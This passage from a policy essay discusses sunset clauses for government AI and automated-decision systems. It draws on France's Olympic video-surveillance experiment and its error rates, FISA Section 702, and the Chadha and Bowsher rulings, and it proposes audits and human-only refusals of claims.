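The law banned facial recognition and any other use of biometric data to identify people. The authorities couldn't automatically link the images to other databases, and an alert alone couldn't justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. The system was therefore a decision-support tool, and an operator had to look at the screen and decide what to do.

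Each use also needed permission from the prefect, the government's local representative. The Constitutional Council upheld the law on condition that prefects end a permission immediately if the reasons for it no longer apply. The law therefore combined an expiry date with controls over each event.

Parliament also required an evaluation before the law expired. A committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior member of France's highest administrative court, examined how the Paris police and the city's transport operators had used the software. Its performance depended heavily on the task and the position of the cameras. The software was fairly good at spotting people who were in closed areas or moving in the wrong direction, but it had trouble counting people in dense crowds.

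Abandoned objects were even harder to detect. The national railway, SNCF, reported 270 alerts, of which 62 per cent were false and only 21 (about 8 per cent) were useful. The software mistook cleaning equipment and street furniture, among other things, for abandoned luggage. Staff had to check roughly 13 alerts to find one worth acting on. That rate might be acceptable in a search for bombs, but not in deciding whom to accuse of fraud.

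In September 2024, before the committee finished its work, the Paris police chief called for the experiment to continue. In February 2025, with the mixed findings available, the government asked the National Assembly to amend a transport security bill to extend the experiment until the end of 2027. Parliament passed the bill with a slightly shorter extension.

On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it wasn't sufficiently connected to the original bill. The experiment had expired three weeks earlier. The government then put a new period, to the end of 2027, into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, and the Senate approved that bill in June 2025.

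The government still wanted to keep the software after the evaluation, but critics could now cite the evaluation's figures. The rule against unrelated amendments then prevented a quick renewal in a bill on another subject. Congress has no equivalent rule that courts will enforce. The House requires amendments to be relevant to the bill, but a majority can waive that requirement, and supporters of Section 702 could legally put its renewal in the defence bill.

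### Arguments about temporary laws

Jacob Gersen, a law professor, made a general case for temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Legislators often have to respond to a new problem before they know much about it. A temporary law lets them learn from its effects before committing themselves, and a mistake does less lasting damage. The expiry also gives the next legislature more say over a policy that the executive would otherwise control.

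Automated decisions fit this argument well. Before launch, Congress could see test results but couldn't know how many people would fail to answer a letter or how staff would use a score. It could learn both from five years of real cases, provided someone had collected the data.

Rebecca Kysar, who studies tax law, is more sceptical. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), she argues that temporary tax breaks give interest groups a reason to keep lobbying and legislators a reason to keep them coming back. The federal tax credit for research began as a temporary measure in 1981, and Congress extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Businesses had to pay for lobbying at each deadline and couldn't be sure of the credit when planning their research.

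A supplier of fraud software would have the same incentive, since it could lose a large contract, and it would know the expiry date years in advance. Most of the people whose payments its model had wrongly stopped would never hear about the vote. Permanent laws attract lobbying too, but regular deadlines favor those who can afford to lobby at each one. An independent report on wrongly stopped payments would at least show Congress what these claimants had lost.

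Opponents also worry about a sudden loss of service. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), published before the lapse, quoted military chiefs who warned that losing the power would increase risks to American forces. The safety net prevented that loss, so the lapse doesn't show whether the chiefs were right. A benefits agency that had cut its staff would be in more immediate trouble if its software had to stop overnight.

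Legislators who fear such a loss may renew a bad system because they see no alternative. A long transition makes it safer to refuse renewal but easier to miss the deadline.

### Eighty-nine renewals a year

The federal inventory for 2025 lists 445 high-impact uses of AI. If each had its own legal authority that expired after five years, and the dates were spread evenly, Congress would have to consider 89 renewals a year. The 2023–24 Congress enacted 274 laws, or 137 a year, so the renewals alone would equal about two-thirds of that number. The Texas commission, which has staff who do little else, reviews about 11 bodies a year.

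The true number could be lower, because some of the 445 are not yet in use, or higher, because the inventory omits fixed-rule software. Either way, Congress would probably respond to dozens of technical bills by renewing everything in one vote.

The model clause avoids most of this work by authorising classes of decisions instead of individual systems. If the 445 uses fell into 40 classes, such as checking identities at airports or stopping benefits for suspected fraud, Congress would consider eight renewals a year, each covering about 11 systems. The expiry dates would have to be staggered by giving some classes a shorter first term, or all 40 would expire in the same year.

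A good average across a class of systems could hide one bad system, just as a good average for one system can hide a group it treats badly. Agencies should therefore report results for every system, even if Congress votes on the whole class. Congress could then renew the class and exclude the bad system by name.

### Why Congress can't simply keep a veto

Congress once wrote many statutes that let one chamber or a committee veto an agency's action, but the Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress therefore cannot take the easier route of letting agencies use a system until such a veto.

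Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the law allowed either chamber to cancel the suspension, and the House did so. The Court held that this vote changed Chadha's legal rights and was therefore legislation. The Constitution requires legislation to pass both chambers and go to the President for signature or veto. Even a resolution passed by both chambers wouldn't have been enough unless it also went to the President.

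A sunset clause is lawful because both chambers pass it and the President signs it, or Congress overrides a veto, before the authority begins. The authority then ends on the expiry date unless a new law renews it. Either chamber can therefore end the authority by refusing to renew it, which gives it much of the power it lost in *Chadha*, but only on that date. If the fraud model started failing in its second year, Congress would need to pass another law to stop it early.

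Congress could write an earlier end into the original statute. For example, the authority could lapse if an independent official found that more than 5 per cent of a system's payment stops were wrong. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court barred Congress from giving executive powers to GAO's Comptroller General, because Congress can remove that officer. GAO could therefore investigate and report the error rate, but someone in the executive branch would have to make the finding that ended the authority.

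Congress can also require an agency to report a change and wait, say, 60 days before making it. That gives legislators time to hold a hearing or pass a law, though the agency can go ahead if they do neither.

### Making the review count

Independent checks of randomly chosen cases should begin on the day a system starts. If they begin only when renewal is near, investigators may no longer be able to find the employer or the claimant. Agencies should publish the results. Evaluators should be able to inspect the raw records as well as the agency's totals, given the dispute over unlogged FBI searches.

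The evaluation also has to arrive in time for legislators to use it. France's law required a report by the end of December 2024 on a permission that expired in March 2025. Under the model clause, the agency would report a year before expiry, which would leave time for GAO to check the figures and for committees to hear from claimants. Congress could also require a recommendation on whether to renew each class, renew it with changes or let it end.

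The House and Senate could adopt rules that guaranteed a separate vote on each renewal and kept renewals out of defence and spending bills. Each chamber can change its own rules, so these would be weaker than the French restriction, but a majority would have to set them aside publicly. The bill to create a federal sunset commission has the same problem, because it would allow a two-year extension only by a supermajority, and a later Congress could repeal that requirement with an ordinary law.

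The expiry should do as little harm to claimants as possible. Congress could borrow Finnish Customs' approach and let software keep approving claims after the date, but allow only officials to refuse a claim or stop a payment. People with straightforward cases would still get their money, and the agency could no longer automate the decisions that could hurt them.

Such a rule would also reduce the number of staff the agency needed in reserve. Suppose the software makes 200,000 decisions a year and 10 per cent go against the claimant. At an hour per case and 1,650 working hours a year, officials would need about 121 people to take over every decision, but only 12 to take over the 20,000 refusals and payment stops. Congress could require the agency to keep those 12 trained and employed throughout the five years, and they could reinvestigate the random sample in the meantime.
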